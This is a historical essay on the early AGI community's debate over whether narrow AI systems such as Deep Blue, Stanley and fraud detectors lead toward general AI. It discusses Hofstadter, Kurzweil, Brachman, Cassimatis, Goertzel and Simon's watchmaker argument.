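# Does narrow AI lead to general AI? The debate in the early AGI community

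## Chess, narrow AI and the start of the AGI community, 1958 to 2006

Narrow AI is software that performs one kind of task, possibly better than any person, but cannot apply that skill to other tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones it was not built for. By the late 2000s there was plenty of narrow AI but no AGI, and researchers disagreed over whether work on narrow AI was bringing AGI any closer. Most of the argument took place between 2002 and 2011, among a small group who wanted to build general systems and who set up a workshop, conferences and a journal for the purpose. The question is older than the group, and for about forty years people debated it mainly in relation to chess.

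### Chess as a stand-in for intelligence

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon thought in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of the human intellect. Their own chess program, NSS, ran on a computer called Johnniac. Their view was reasonable at the time, because strong human players plan, recognise patterns and learn from their defeats, and nobody could yet point to another way of playing well. Simon was less reasonable about the date. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

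The same three men also tried to achieve generality directly, with a program they named the General Problem Solver. It broke a goal into subgoals, and kept breaking those down until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, say it solved the Towers of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs) and sums in which letters stand for digits. They don't consider these general problems, because the program did no learning. This early program was therefore narrow despite its name, and most researchers then went back to single tasks.

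Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, wrote that AI proceeds largely by tackling one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements. A historian can trace the work on each task, such as game-playing, theorem-proving or medical diagnosis. He treated these tasks as mostly separate from the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing a problem, recognising things and acquiring knowledge. On this view, AI can take on many more tasks with little progress on those functions, and someone reading only the list of tasks would not notice.

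In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might well turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he cautions about hindsight.

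Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a chess machine to reveal what general intelligence is, whereas Hofstadter claimed that such a machine would need to have general intelligence itself. His claim is much easier to test, because a single specialised program that beats the world champion refutes it.

### How Deep Blue won

That happened in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games. Kasparov had won a match against an earlier version the year before, and the result surprised specialists too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott admitted telling his introductory class after the first match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

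Deep Blue chose its moves by searching a tree of every legal move from the current position, every reply to each move, and so on. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* single moves ahead means examining about 35^*d* positions. For twelve moves, six by each side, that is about 3.4 × 10^18 positions. At 200 million positions a second, the speed usually given for Deep Blue, examining them all would take more than 500 years.

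Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that one of the opponent's replies to another move wins a knight. It can drop that second move at once, because the remaining replies could only make it worse. If the program looks at the best moves first, the count falls from 35^*d* to roughly 2 × 35^(*d*/2). For twelve moves, that is about 3.7 billion positions, which would take about eighteen seconds at the same speed. This is the ideal case, and Deep Blue followed forcing lines further than quiet ones rather than searching to one fixed depth, but the arithmetic shows why speed mattered so much. Newell and Simon were among the inventors of the method.

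The search has to stop long before checkmate, so the program uses an evaluation function to score unfinished positions. The function adds up weighted features of a position, such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the kings and the state of the pawns. Deep Blue's engineers took terms for it from chess books and added others to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. A grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, advised them, and they also gave the machine a guide to opening moves. The program carries the scores back up the search tree, taking the highest available score when it is to move and assuming the lowest when its opponent is. It then plays the move with the best score at the top of the tree.

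The hardware was also specialized for chess. IBM's engineers designed a chip that did nothing but generate and evaluate chess positions, at a rate of 2 to 2.5 million a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process a single position, so one chip matched a machine running 100 billion instructions a second. The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 of these chips, attached to 30 ordinary processors. Together they could in principle have examined about a billion positions a second, but the average was nearer 200 million because it is hard to split a search tree among hundreds of processors and keep them all usefully busy. Hsu added that anyone willing to spend the money could build a machine more than a hundred times faster from the same chips, so computer chess could keep improving by adding more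 of the same hardware.

Hardly any of this was useful for other tasks. The move generator encodes how chess pieces move. The evaluation function is about pawns and kings, and its weights mean nothing elsewhere. The search method could carry over, but only to tasks that, like chess, have a complete list of legal moves, exact knowledge of what each move does, an opponent whose interests are directly opposed to one's own, and a usable score for positions short of the end. Treating a patient with a fever, for example, meets none of these conditions.

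After the 1996 match, Davis wrote that all Deep Blue could do was "generate a next move of extraordinary quality." Davis's examples of what it could not do all came from chess. The machine had no notion of strategy or of a fork (an attack on two pieces at once), and it could not tell anyone what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

### What Hofstadter and McCarthy said afterwards

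Hofstadter had given up his prediction about chess before the decisive match, but he kept his view of intelligence. In February 1996, when Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match, he told reporters that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. The Spokesman-Review printed the remark, along with his comment that one can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

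Hofstadter remained interested in what such programs could do. After the 1997 match he organised public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity, and Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* lists chess and go among the first subjects. But his main complaint had changed. In a profile by James Somers, which The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) discusses, Hofstadter objects that very few people in AI care how human intelligence works. In another passage, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", since we learn nothing from it about how Kasparov sees a board. This complaint about explanation is separate from the question of generality, because psychologists could learn nothing from a fully general program and a lot from a narrow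 model of one human skill.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 and invented alpha-beta independently of Newell and Simon, put the blame partly on the game itself. In a talk on why human-level AI had proved harder than it seemed in 1955, quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, he conceded that chess programs capture some of the abilities of human players, but said they rely on the limited effective branching of the chess tree, meaning that few moves at each point need serious attention. He had been sharper in June 1997, when he reviewed a book on the Kasparov matches for *Science*. He wrote that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if researchers had put their efforts into breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science and some very fast flies.

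Davis defended Hofstadter on different grounds. He argued that the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov won it by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering play in that direction. Kasparov lost a year later, so Davis could no longer rely on this example. He had allowed for this in advance, and held that a reasoner able to abstract would remain far more adaptable than one without the ability, whatever happened in chess. That may well be true, but if no chess result can count against the claim, chess results can't support it either.

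### The inference that failed

The early predictions rested on the argument that if a person needs general intelligence to do a task, a machine that does the task must also have it.

The first premise applies only to people. The conclusion also requires that nothing can do X without general intelligence, which Deep Blue showed to be false for chess. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* made the point with pocket calculators. People cannot do arithmetic without using their minds, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, not that the calculator has one.

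The inference is natural, though, and Kasparov, who had good reason to be careful, made it during a game. His Time article *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* describes the first game of the 1996 match, in which Deep Blue pushed a pawn where he could easily take it. He could see no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back. He called the move "extremely human" and said he might have played it himself on instinct. A search that reaches far enough to find adequate compensation for the pawn will produce the same move without instinct.

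In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made an illogical sacrifice. Kasparov suspected that a human had interfered; the other possibility, that the machine had thought of the move itself, was more alarming. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports that Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, later explained the move as a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random.

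It would be going too far to say that success at a task is no evidence of generality. How much evidence it gives depends on how likely a narrow program would have been to succeed. In the notation of probability:

odds that the system is general, given success at X = prior odds × P(success at X | general) ÷ P(success at X | narrow)

In 1979 hardly anyone could describe a narrow program that would beat every human player. The chance of such a program winning, the bottom of the fraction, looked close to zero, so a win at chess looked like strong evidence of general intelligence. Once IBM had built one, a win was evidence of almost nothing. Any task proposed in place of chess raises the same question of whether a narrow program could do it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that the researcher Selmer Bringsjord proposed a test of the ability to create, for instance by writing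 fiction, because he held that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations. Creating may be a better test, but the argument is the same with a new task, and the premise that there is only one way to do that task still needs a defence.

McDermott noticed the opposite mistake within days of the match. Many people, he wrote, were rushing to assure everyone that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a program with no general intelligence might still contain a method, or have an effect, that matters to people trying to build general intelligence.

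### What programs could do by 2007

Chess was the most famous narrow success of the period. Two others came up often in the debates of the following years.

| Year | Task | What happened | Did it beat people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov | Yes, the reigning world champion |
| 2005 | Driving across desert | Stanley, a car from Stanford University, won a race of about 132 miles with nobody on board; DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the event | Untested: only driverless vehicles took part, on a closed course |
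| 2007 | Checkers | Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved the game, proving that it ends in a draw if neither side errs | Yes, in the strongest sense: a program that plays by the proof cannot lose |

The last column covers very different achievements. Deep Blue won one close match against one man, who might have won a seventh game. The checkers result is a proof, so no future player can overturn it. The desert race didn't compare machines with people, and most adults with a driving licence could have finished the course. Yet driving was in some ways the hardest of the three to automate. When the race was first run, in 2004, no vehicle got as far as eight miles. A task's difficulty for people turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, which is another reason to distrust the argument from X.

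None of the three systems could do either of the other two tasks, or begin to learn how.

### Narrow AI, AGI and the two meanings of strong AI

Writers in this debate define its terms differently. Pennachin and Goertzel use "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem-proving. They define AGI as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains, and they add that it controls itself autonomously and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. This addition is unnecessary here, because the dispute over whether narrow AI leads to AGI would be the same if a system could solve problems in every domain without having worries or feelings.

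Pennachin and Goertzel also give a fuller, more useful list of requirements. An AGI system should be able to solve problems without being restricted to a domain, in the sense that a person can. It should use its general and specialised abilities together, learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new kinds of problem as it gains experience with them. They expect such a system to have specialities, as people do. They point out that human intelligence is "not all that general", since most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, and humans are far from fully general.

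Pei Wang, another founder of the field, addresses the common misreading that AGI must solve every kind of problem. His overview *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), which he has kept up to date, repeats a formula from a paper he wrote with Goertzel: AGI does not have to solve every kind of problem, but it has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". This moves the test from what a system can do today to what it could learn to do. The definition is better but harder to apply, because nobody can list what a system might learn.

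Peter Voss, also one of the founders, distinguishes narrow AI from AGI by whose intelligence solves the problem. Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that in narrow AI the programmer's ingenuity solves the problem and the program carries out the solution, while an AGI would do the adapting and solving itself. By this standard, much of what Kasparov faced in 1997 was the intelligence of IBM's engineers and of Joel Benjamin, applied at very high speed. Voss runs a company that pursues AGI by its own route, and the paper is partly a case for that route, but the distinction is sound without it.

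Many writers use "human-level AI", meaning AI that can do what a typical person can do mentally, as a synonym for AGI, though some AGI researchers rejected human ability as the standard. "Strong AI" has two established and largely unrelated meanings. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it for human-level AI. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, and he attacked that claim with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to look up the characters and copy out the prescribed answers. To people outside, he seems to follow the conversation, but he understands none of it. Searle held that a computer is always in this man's position.

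Searle's argument applies to general as well as narrow AI, though readers often take it to be about narrowness. Distillations, for example, says he claimed that all AI must remain adept at one task. But the man in the room can answer questions about anything the rulebook covers, and the argument is just as strong if the book covers everything. A machine could therefore be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense but not in Searle's. The Wilson Quarterly used the term in a further sense when it called Deep Blue's win a victory for proponents of strong AI, whom it described as believing that all human thought breaks down into mathematical operations. The win was not a victory for strong AI in either established sense, because human-level AI requires much more than chess, and Searle would have denied that the machine had a mind however it behaved.

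### The founding of the AGI community

Mainstream AI moved away from general-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly, according to Wang, because the problem had proved so hard. By 2001 several researchers had separately decided it was time to return to such systems, and they agreed to write a book together. Voss and Jovanović write that three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Voss himself, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 for the book's title. They were probably not the first to use the phrase, as Wang concedes, but their use caught on. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book, which came out in 2006.

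In the collection, Wang wrote about NARS, a reasoning system with its own logic of uncertainty. Marcus Hutter contributed AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general agent, though no computer can run the model. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve specialised neural circuits and assemble them into a mind, while Goertzel and Pennachin described Novamente, which combined ideas from several schools of AI. The editors acknowledged that none of the approaches had been "terribly successful yet, in AGI terms", and that a good share of the contributors had to be seriously wrong, since the chapters contradicted one another. They also acknowledged that other researchers tended to treat AGI as if it were a perpetual motion machine.

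A workshop with around 40 people followed in the same year. The group held its first conference in 2008, launched a journal in 2009 and founded a society. Here, "AGI community" means this group and the people who read and wrote its books and mailing lists. They did not agree on a definition of AGI or on how to build it, but according to Wang they shared the opinion that intelligence should be studied as a whole. In their introduction to the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel replied to eight common objections, including that general-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones, that AI research already includes AGI, and that it was too early to start working on AGI.

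Wang notes that between about 2004 and 2007 people in mainstream AI also called for work on general systems, and that books by Kurzweil and by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, brought the same hopes to a wider public. Still, the organised community was tiny, and its members had joined because they thought the rest of the field was taking the wrong approach, so their views on narrow AI should be read with that in mind. They did not think narrow AI was worthless, however. Pennachin and Goertzel grant that solving narrow problems in isolation contributes to the larger goal "to a certain extent", and dispute only how much.

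### Four questions in one

People debating whether narrow AI leads to general AI were often answering different questions, so their answers did not have to agree.

One question is whether the program itself generalises. A program does so if, with its code unchanged, it can handle a task its builders did not foresee, or at least learn the task faster because of what it already knows (researchers call this transfer). Deep Blue clearly does not generalise in this sense, and pointing out that it cannot talk about poetry shows only this. The answer is less clear for later systems such as AlphaZero, which in 2017 mastered three board games with one learning method.

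Another question is whether several narrow programs could be combined into a general one. A system that switches between a chess program, a driving program and a diagnostic program has three skills, but it would not necessarily be able to learn a fourth. Kurzweil expected narrow systems to add up to general AI. Pennachin and Goertzel did not think that simply assembling modules from different schools of AI would work, and said that in their own attempt at integration most of the ideas had to be "reinvented".

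Researchers can sometimes reuse a method from one narrow program in another. Alpha-beta, which dates from the 1950s, served checkers programs as well as Deep Blue. But researchers transferred the method themselves, and none of the programs became more general as a result. A method may also be useful only for a limited range of tasks. Alpha-beta works across a family of two-player games but is little help outside it, so an example of reuse shows that a technique applies to more than one task, but not that it extends to general intelligence.

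Finally, the use of narrow programs could affect progress towards AGI indirectly, by changing the economy and research. In 1998 Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which human players consult a computer during the game. The programs were as narrow as before, but they changed what their users could do. If narrow tools made chip designers or programmers much more productive, they might bring AGI closer even if none of their code ended up in it. They might equally delay AGI by drawing money and talented people towards whatever sells.

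## The case that narrow systems add up to general intelligence, 2002 to 2007

Ray Kurzweil was the best-known advocate of the view that narrow AI was already growing into general AI. He argued for it in a 2002 reply to the technology magazine *Red Herring* and in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the same years, several senior figures in mainstream AI put forward a more cautious version. They thought researchers had separately built many of the parts of an intelligent system and should now connect them, though they expected this to be hard.

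### Kurzweil on the spread of narrow AI

Kurzweil pointed out that narrow programs had become common. They detected credit-card fraud, read electrocardiograms and routed phone calls, and he said much of the economy would stop if they all failed at once. He added that programmers were increasingly combining several methods in one program. He expected this trend to lead to strong AI, by which he meant human-level AI, without a separate project to build it.

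In a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, Kurzweil described a team whose translation systems, by his account, did about as well as professional translators, though nobody on the team spoke Arabic. This example supports his case better than Deep Blue, whose engineers supplied much of its chess knowledge by hand. The translation team had no knowledge of Arabic to supply, so the system must have learned it from examples of translated text. By Voss's standard of whose intelligence solves the problem, the translation system solved more of the problem itself than Deep Blue did.

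The translation system still only translated. Kurzweil's evidence shows that narrow programs became more numerous and combined more methods, but general AI requires each system to do more tasks. A bank that combines a neural network with hand-written rules may get better fraud detection, but the combined system still can't read an electrocardiogram. To support his conclusion, Kurzweil would have needed to show that builders were spending less effort on each new task because of what their earlier systems had learned. His examples were a much better answer to critics who said that AI had failed and produced nothing useful.

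### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil also forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that nobody could tell its conversation from a person's, and he made a bet on it. He based the date on a projection of computer hardware and a claim about brain science, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. People often treat the forecast as part of his argument about narrow AI, but the date doesn't depend on that argument.

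The hardware part is simple arithmetic. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 computations a second by the early 2030s, when the world would be spending about $10^12 a year on computing. One year's new machines would then provide:

($10^12 ÷ $10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26 computations a second

That equals his figure for the whole of humanity. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 computations a second by the mid-2040s, which would make each year's new hardware a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. He therefore dated the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, to around 2045. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation would require machines a billion times more powerful than humanity, when they would already match it in the early 2030s.

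Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the software of intelligence mattered even more. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means studying it in detail to work out how it operates. According to the book, the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year, the databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data.

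Data that doubled every year from 2005 to 2029 would grow about 17 million-fold, but understanding might not keep pace. If each doubling taught neuroscientists the same fixed amount, their understanding would grow only linearly. Kurzweil needed it to grow exponentially, and fast enough to be ready when the hardware was. As AI Impacts points out, he did not measure software progress in years or compare it with hardware progress.

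A critic named Shapiro had made a similar objection to Kurzweil in *Commentary*, writing that advances in brain scanning had not yet brought vastly more knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil replied that this was inconsistent with the doublings seen every year, but his reply addressed quantity rather than Shapiro's question about understanding.

Kurzweil's two arguments meet in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, where he says that reverse engineering the brain is not the only route to strong AI, but that it supplies knowledge which researchers then combine with other approaches. On this account, brain science would improve the narrow methods until they were no longer narrow. The idea is reasonable, but it depends mostly on neuroscience, since he would not have needed brain scans if combining existing methods were enough.

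### Brain scans, self-improvement and Goertzel's defence

In 1997, Drew McDermott warned against dismissing Deep Blue as irrelevant to the future of AI. In 2006, he published a critique of Kurzweil, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*. Any forecast like Kurzweil's faces two difficulties, one about brain scans and one about self-improving machines.

A brain scan records structure or activity, but it does not by itself show which details do the computing or what they compute. Suppose someone had a perfect picture of Deep Blue's 480 chips but had never heard of chess. They could trace every wire and still have great trouble working out that one group of circuits scored the king's safety. They would need a theory of what the machine was for, which a more detailed picture would not provide.

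The other difficulty concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at doing the same. According to the argument, a machine as intelligent as a human AI researcher could do AI research. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, so machines would soon be far more intelligent than people. As a reason to expect AI to succeed, this argument is circular, because it assumes from the start a machine that can do what a human researcher does.

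Goertzel's *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) responded to both Kurzweil's book and McDermott's critique. Goertzel had other scenarios of his own, but he concluded that Kurzweil had done an excellent job of filling out "one particular plausible scenario", in which human-level AI first arrives through brain emulation, meaning a working software copy of a human brain.

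Emulation would remove much of the difficulty with scans, because anyone who can copy a brain accurately enough does not have to understand it, just as someone can copy a page of Arabic without being able to read it. But they would still have to know which details of the brain to keep, as a copyist of Arabic has to know that the dots matter and the grain of the paper doesn't. In 2007 neuroscientists could not say with any confidence whether those details were the connections between cells, the chemistry inside them or something else.

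The self-improvement argument can also avoid circularity, but only if it is limited to what happens after brain emulation, or some other route, produces the first human-level AI. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 can be read this way. But then the argument doesn't support the claim that human-level AI is coming, and that claim depends entirely on the route chosen for the first step.

Goertzel's defence also supports Kurzweil less than it may seem to. Calling a scenario plausible is enough to answer someone who says it can't happen, but a dated forecast needs much more support. And brain emulation, if it worked, would reach general intelligence without fraud detectors or chess programs, so it is little evidence on whether narrow systems add up to general intelligence.

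### Connecting the parts

Mainstream researchers addressed that question more directly. Several did so in the winter of 2005, when the magazine of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, marked the association's 25th anniversary. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, recalled that the young field had attacked and excluded neural networks, pattern recognition and even probability theory as pretenders. He wrote that the field had since outgrown this and now had a comprehensive toolbox, so architecture and integration had become the central issues. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, wrote that the most important challenge facing AI was getting components to interact in larger systems, including components built by quite different methods.

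Both assumed that the parts were in fairly good shape. Sloman also wanted to reassemble the field, but he was less positive about its condition. In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, Sloman (2006) traced some of its fragmentation to early predictions that had not come true. He argued that researchers kept blaming the failure on the wrong tools or mechanisms and moved to new ones in waves of fashion, until the factions knew little about each other's work. If he was right, the tools in Mackworth's toolbox existed, but hardly any researchers knew how to use more than one kind.

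Ronald Brachman made the fullest case for integration in his presidential address to AAAI. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, said that AI had been a unified field 25 years earlier but had since split into specialties whose researchers had little interest in one another's work. He thought this could defeat the whole purpose of AI because, in his view, intelligence comes from many connected components that are not intelligent in isolation but produce intelligent behaviour when they work together. If everyone studies one component, nobody studies how the components interact, and the field as a whole could fail even if every specialty succeeded on its own terms.

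Brachman and Kurzweil both expected intelligence to come from combining separate parts, but they disagreed about whether AI was moving in that direction. Kurzweil saw a trend towards combination that would continue on its own. Brachman saw researchers drifting apart, and wanted grand challenges and large integrated projects to bring them back together. They may both have been right, since Kurzweil was looking mainly at products and Brachman at research communities. A company will combine two methods if that improves a product, but it has no similar reason to work out how vision, memory and planning should fit together in a general system.

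### Cassimatis and the problem of too many methods

Most of the June 2006 issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine* (*Vol. 27 No. 2*) was about reaching human-level intelligence through integrated systems. Nicholas Cassimatis, Erik Mueller and Patrick Winston introduced it, and the topics included robots, virtual humans and cognitive architectures, which are overall designs for how the parts of a mind-like program fit together. So researchers other than the founders of the AGI community also wanted to build whole systems that year.

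Cassimatis's own contribution begins by explaining why existing programs are so hard to connect. Even a narrow question can require almost any kind of knowledge. A program that answers questions about football fixtures may have to find the first game after Thanksgiving, after the next full moon or after the user's daughter's birthday. A program that holds a spoken conversation needs one kind of method to turn sound into words, another to work out the grammar of the sentence and others to guess what the speaker wants. These methods store information differently and run differently, yet each depends on the others' results.

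Cassimatis thought that putting each method in its own module and having the modules exchange messages connected the methods too loosely, because one module receives only the finished output of another and cannot influence it halfway through. In the sentence "John saw the man with the telescope", for example, the grammar allows either John or the other man to have the telescope. If an earlier sentence said that John had just bought one, the program has to use that fact while it is analysing the grammar, before it settles on the wrong reading and passes it on.

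Cassimatis based his solution on an argument from evolution. People reason well about aeroplanes, parliaments and stock markets, none of which existed when the human brain took its present form. They must therefore be using older mechanisms, which presumably evolved for dealing with physical objects and other people. He inferred that a fairly small set of abilities, including reasoning about time, space, cause, belief and desire, could support all the others. He called this set a cognitive substrate, and expected the rest of human-level AI to be relatively easy once researchers had built it.

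The evolutionary argument is good evidence that the old mechanisms are enough for human intelligence, but weaker evidence that there are few of them, since evolution had a very long time to accumulate mechanisms for bodies and social life.

Cassimatis had also built a system, Polyscheme, to show how different methods might be connected. It contains modules called specialists, each using its own method, such as a neural network or a set of rules. At every step, all the specialists process the same statement, for instance that a certain object is behind a certain box, and each outputs the information it has about it. In a robot, camera data can therefore contradict a plan while the planner is still producing it. The specialists also share a common language, which saves programmers a lot of work. Linking a hundred modules pair by pair could require up to 4,950 connections, but with a shared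 language each module needs only a translator into and out of it.

The main demonstration was a program that analysed the grammar of sentences using a model of physical reasoning. Cassimatis treated a spoken sentence as an event made up of smaller events, with word order as their order in time. Working out what "it" refers to became the same sort of problem as deciding whether two glimpses show the same object. He reported that once he had found these parallels, the parser took very little extra work and needed no new algorithms.

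This is reuse across two very different subjects, and it goes further than the use of alpha-beta in both chess and checkers. But Cassimatis found the parallels himself, so Polyscheme could not yet carry a skill to a new domain without his help. He planned to automate that step and hoped that existing research on analogy would provide much of what was needed. If he was right, most narrow applications would contribute little, and progress would come from work on the few abilities that underlie them.

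### What DARPA's projects showed

The American defence research agency DARPA had already tried several times to build integrated systems. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) describe these attempts in *DARPA's Impact on AI*. Brachman helped to direct the agency's AI programmes in the 2000s, so the account is partly an assessment of their own work. It begins with Shakey, a 1960s robot that was supposed to perceive, plan and act. This proved so difficult that the agency turned to separate problems such as vision, language and planning. It tried integration again in the 1980s with a self-driving land vehicle and an assistant for pilots, but neither project succeeded. After two more decades of mostly separate research, it made another attempt, and this time the results included the desert race that Stanley won in 2005 and a project on personal assistants that led to Apple's Siri.

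This history gives some support to the idea of building the parts first. Integration failed when vision and learning were weak and worked better once they had improved, though much faster computers must also have helped. But the results were a car that drove itself and an assistant that handled requests on a phone. A thoroughly integrated system can still be narrow AI. Stanley, the car, combined perception, planning and action, but integration had made it good at only one task.

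By 2020 Brachman, Gunning and Burke were explicit that "simplistic aggregation" of excellent parts does not produce intelligence. Their example is a person assembling a wooden desk. The person needs to know about boards and screws to see the pieces as separate parts, and needs to know what a desk is for to notice that a drawer is upside down. The person also has to follow the instructions, check whether each action worked and perhaps ask someone for help. They add that ordinary software integration, which makes programs exchange data correctly, does not solve this. If a system learns in several ways at once, the things it learns have to be consistent with each other.

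### Why dividing the problem might work

Even so, it is reasonable to work on the parts separately, because scientists and engineers have often solved hard problems by dividing them. The Wright brothers worked on lift, control and power largely one at a time. They tested small model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901 and flew a glider the next year, before they had an engine. The wind tunnel tests were a step towards an aeroplane even though the tunnel itself could never fly.

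Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why dividing a task into parts can be effective. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the assembly they are working on falls apart. One watchmaker puts all 1,000 parts together in a single assembly. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, joins these into larger groups of ten, and then joins ten larger groups into a watch, which takes 111 small assemblies. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption at each step, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch, and the second needs about 1,200.

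In AI, the argument is that any general system will need functions such as recognising objects, remembering, planning and understanding language. Each is hard enough to occupy a research community for decades, and a researcher can test progress on one without waiting for the rest. Once the parts are good enough, connecting them will still be difficult, but it will be the only problem left. On this view, a narrow program counts as progress as long as it improves a function that a general system needs. A better method for recognising speech would probably qualify, but the special-purpose chess chips in Deep Blue hardly would.

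The argument assumes that parts behave roughly the same in the finished system as they do alone. Simon's watchmaker has groups of ten that hold together by themselves, and he knows what the finished watch looks like. A wing in a wind tunnel is subject to much the same forces as a wing on an aircraft. For the mind, the evidence in 2007 was mixed. Engineers could improve speech recognition for years without touching planning, which suggests that some parts do separate well. But Cassimatis's parser could not determine who had the telescope without knowledge from outside grammar, and the person building the desk could not identify the parts without knowing something about furniture.

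## The AGI researchers' case that narrow AI does not add up, 2002 to 2008

The founders of the AGI community doubted that researchers could perfect the parts of a mind separately and connect them later. According to Pennachin and Goertzel, much narrow AI work assumes that solving subproblems in isolation contributes significantly to building real AI. They granted that it contributes something, but thought cognitive theory and practical experience both suggested that it contributes less than most researchers believed. Their reason was that the best way to build one aspect of a mind alone is often very different from the best way to build it within an integrated system.

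The claim is qualified with "in many cases," so some parts of narrow AI may still carry over to general AI. A general argument therefore can't settle the question, and researchers have to examine each ability separately.

### Analogy without perception

Pei Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that studying analogy without perception leads to distorted models, and cites a 1992 critique by David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter. A program that handles analogy alone typically takes two lists of facts and looks for relations that appear in both. If one list contains the facts that planets circle the sun and that the sun is heavier than they are, and the other contains the same facts about electrons and a nucleus, the program pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The method works, and researchers can test it on as many pairs of lists as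 they like.

But somebody had to write the lists, choosing from thousands of true facts about each thing, and the comparison guides that choice. A person comparing a river to a road thinks of boats, cargo and the towns along the banks, while a person comparing it to a wall thinks of its width, its current and the lack of bridges. A complete mind therefore has to describe things and match them at the same time, using each process to correct the other, and its matching process has to work with descriptions that are unfinished and still changing. Someone who works on matching alone has no reason to design for this, and has a reason not to, because finished lists make the program faster and easier to check.

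Anyone who later wanted to put this program into a complete system would probably have to rewrite most of it, but they would keep the idea that a good analogy matches relations rather than superficial features. That fits Pennachin and Goertzel's position quite well, including their concession.

### Who does the generalising

Goertzel's *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) uses examples closer to the famous successes of the time. A chess program can't play shogi, a related Japanese game. A car that drives itself across a desert can't drive through a city, and a program that diagnoses one kind of cancer can't diagnose another. In each case a programmer has to adapt the software, and Goertzel argued that it is the programmer who generalises. The programmer sees what the two tasks have in common, keeps the code for that and replaces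 the rest.

Shogi is a good example because it is similar to chess. It has a king to trap and a complete list of legal moves, so alpha-beta search applies. But players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which usually gives them many more legal moves than in chess and changes what being a piece ahead is worth. Deep Blue's chips would have been useless for shogi because the moves of chess were built into their circuits. But a programmer who knew both games could reuse the search method straight away.

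The driving example had a real test in November 2007, when DARPA held a race through mock city streets with other traffic. Junior, a car from the Stanford team that had built Stanley for the desert race, came second. Goertzel was right that the engineers had done the generalising, because Stanley did not learn to drive in town; they built another car and wrote a good deal of new software. Yet they must have got there sooner for having built Stanley. The example holds as a claim about programs, but it doesn't rule out that work on one narrow task helps with the next.

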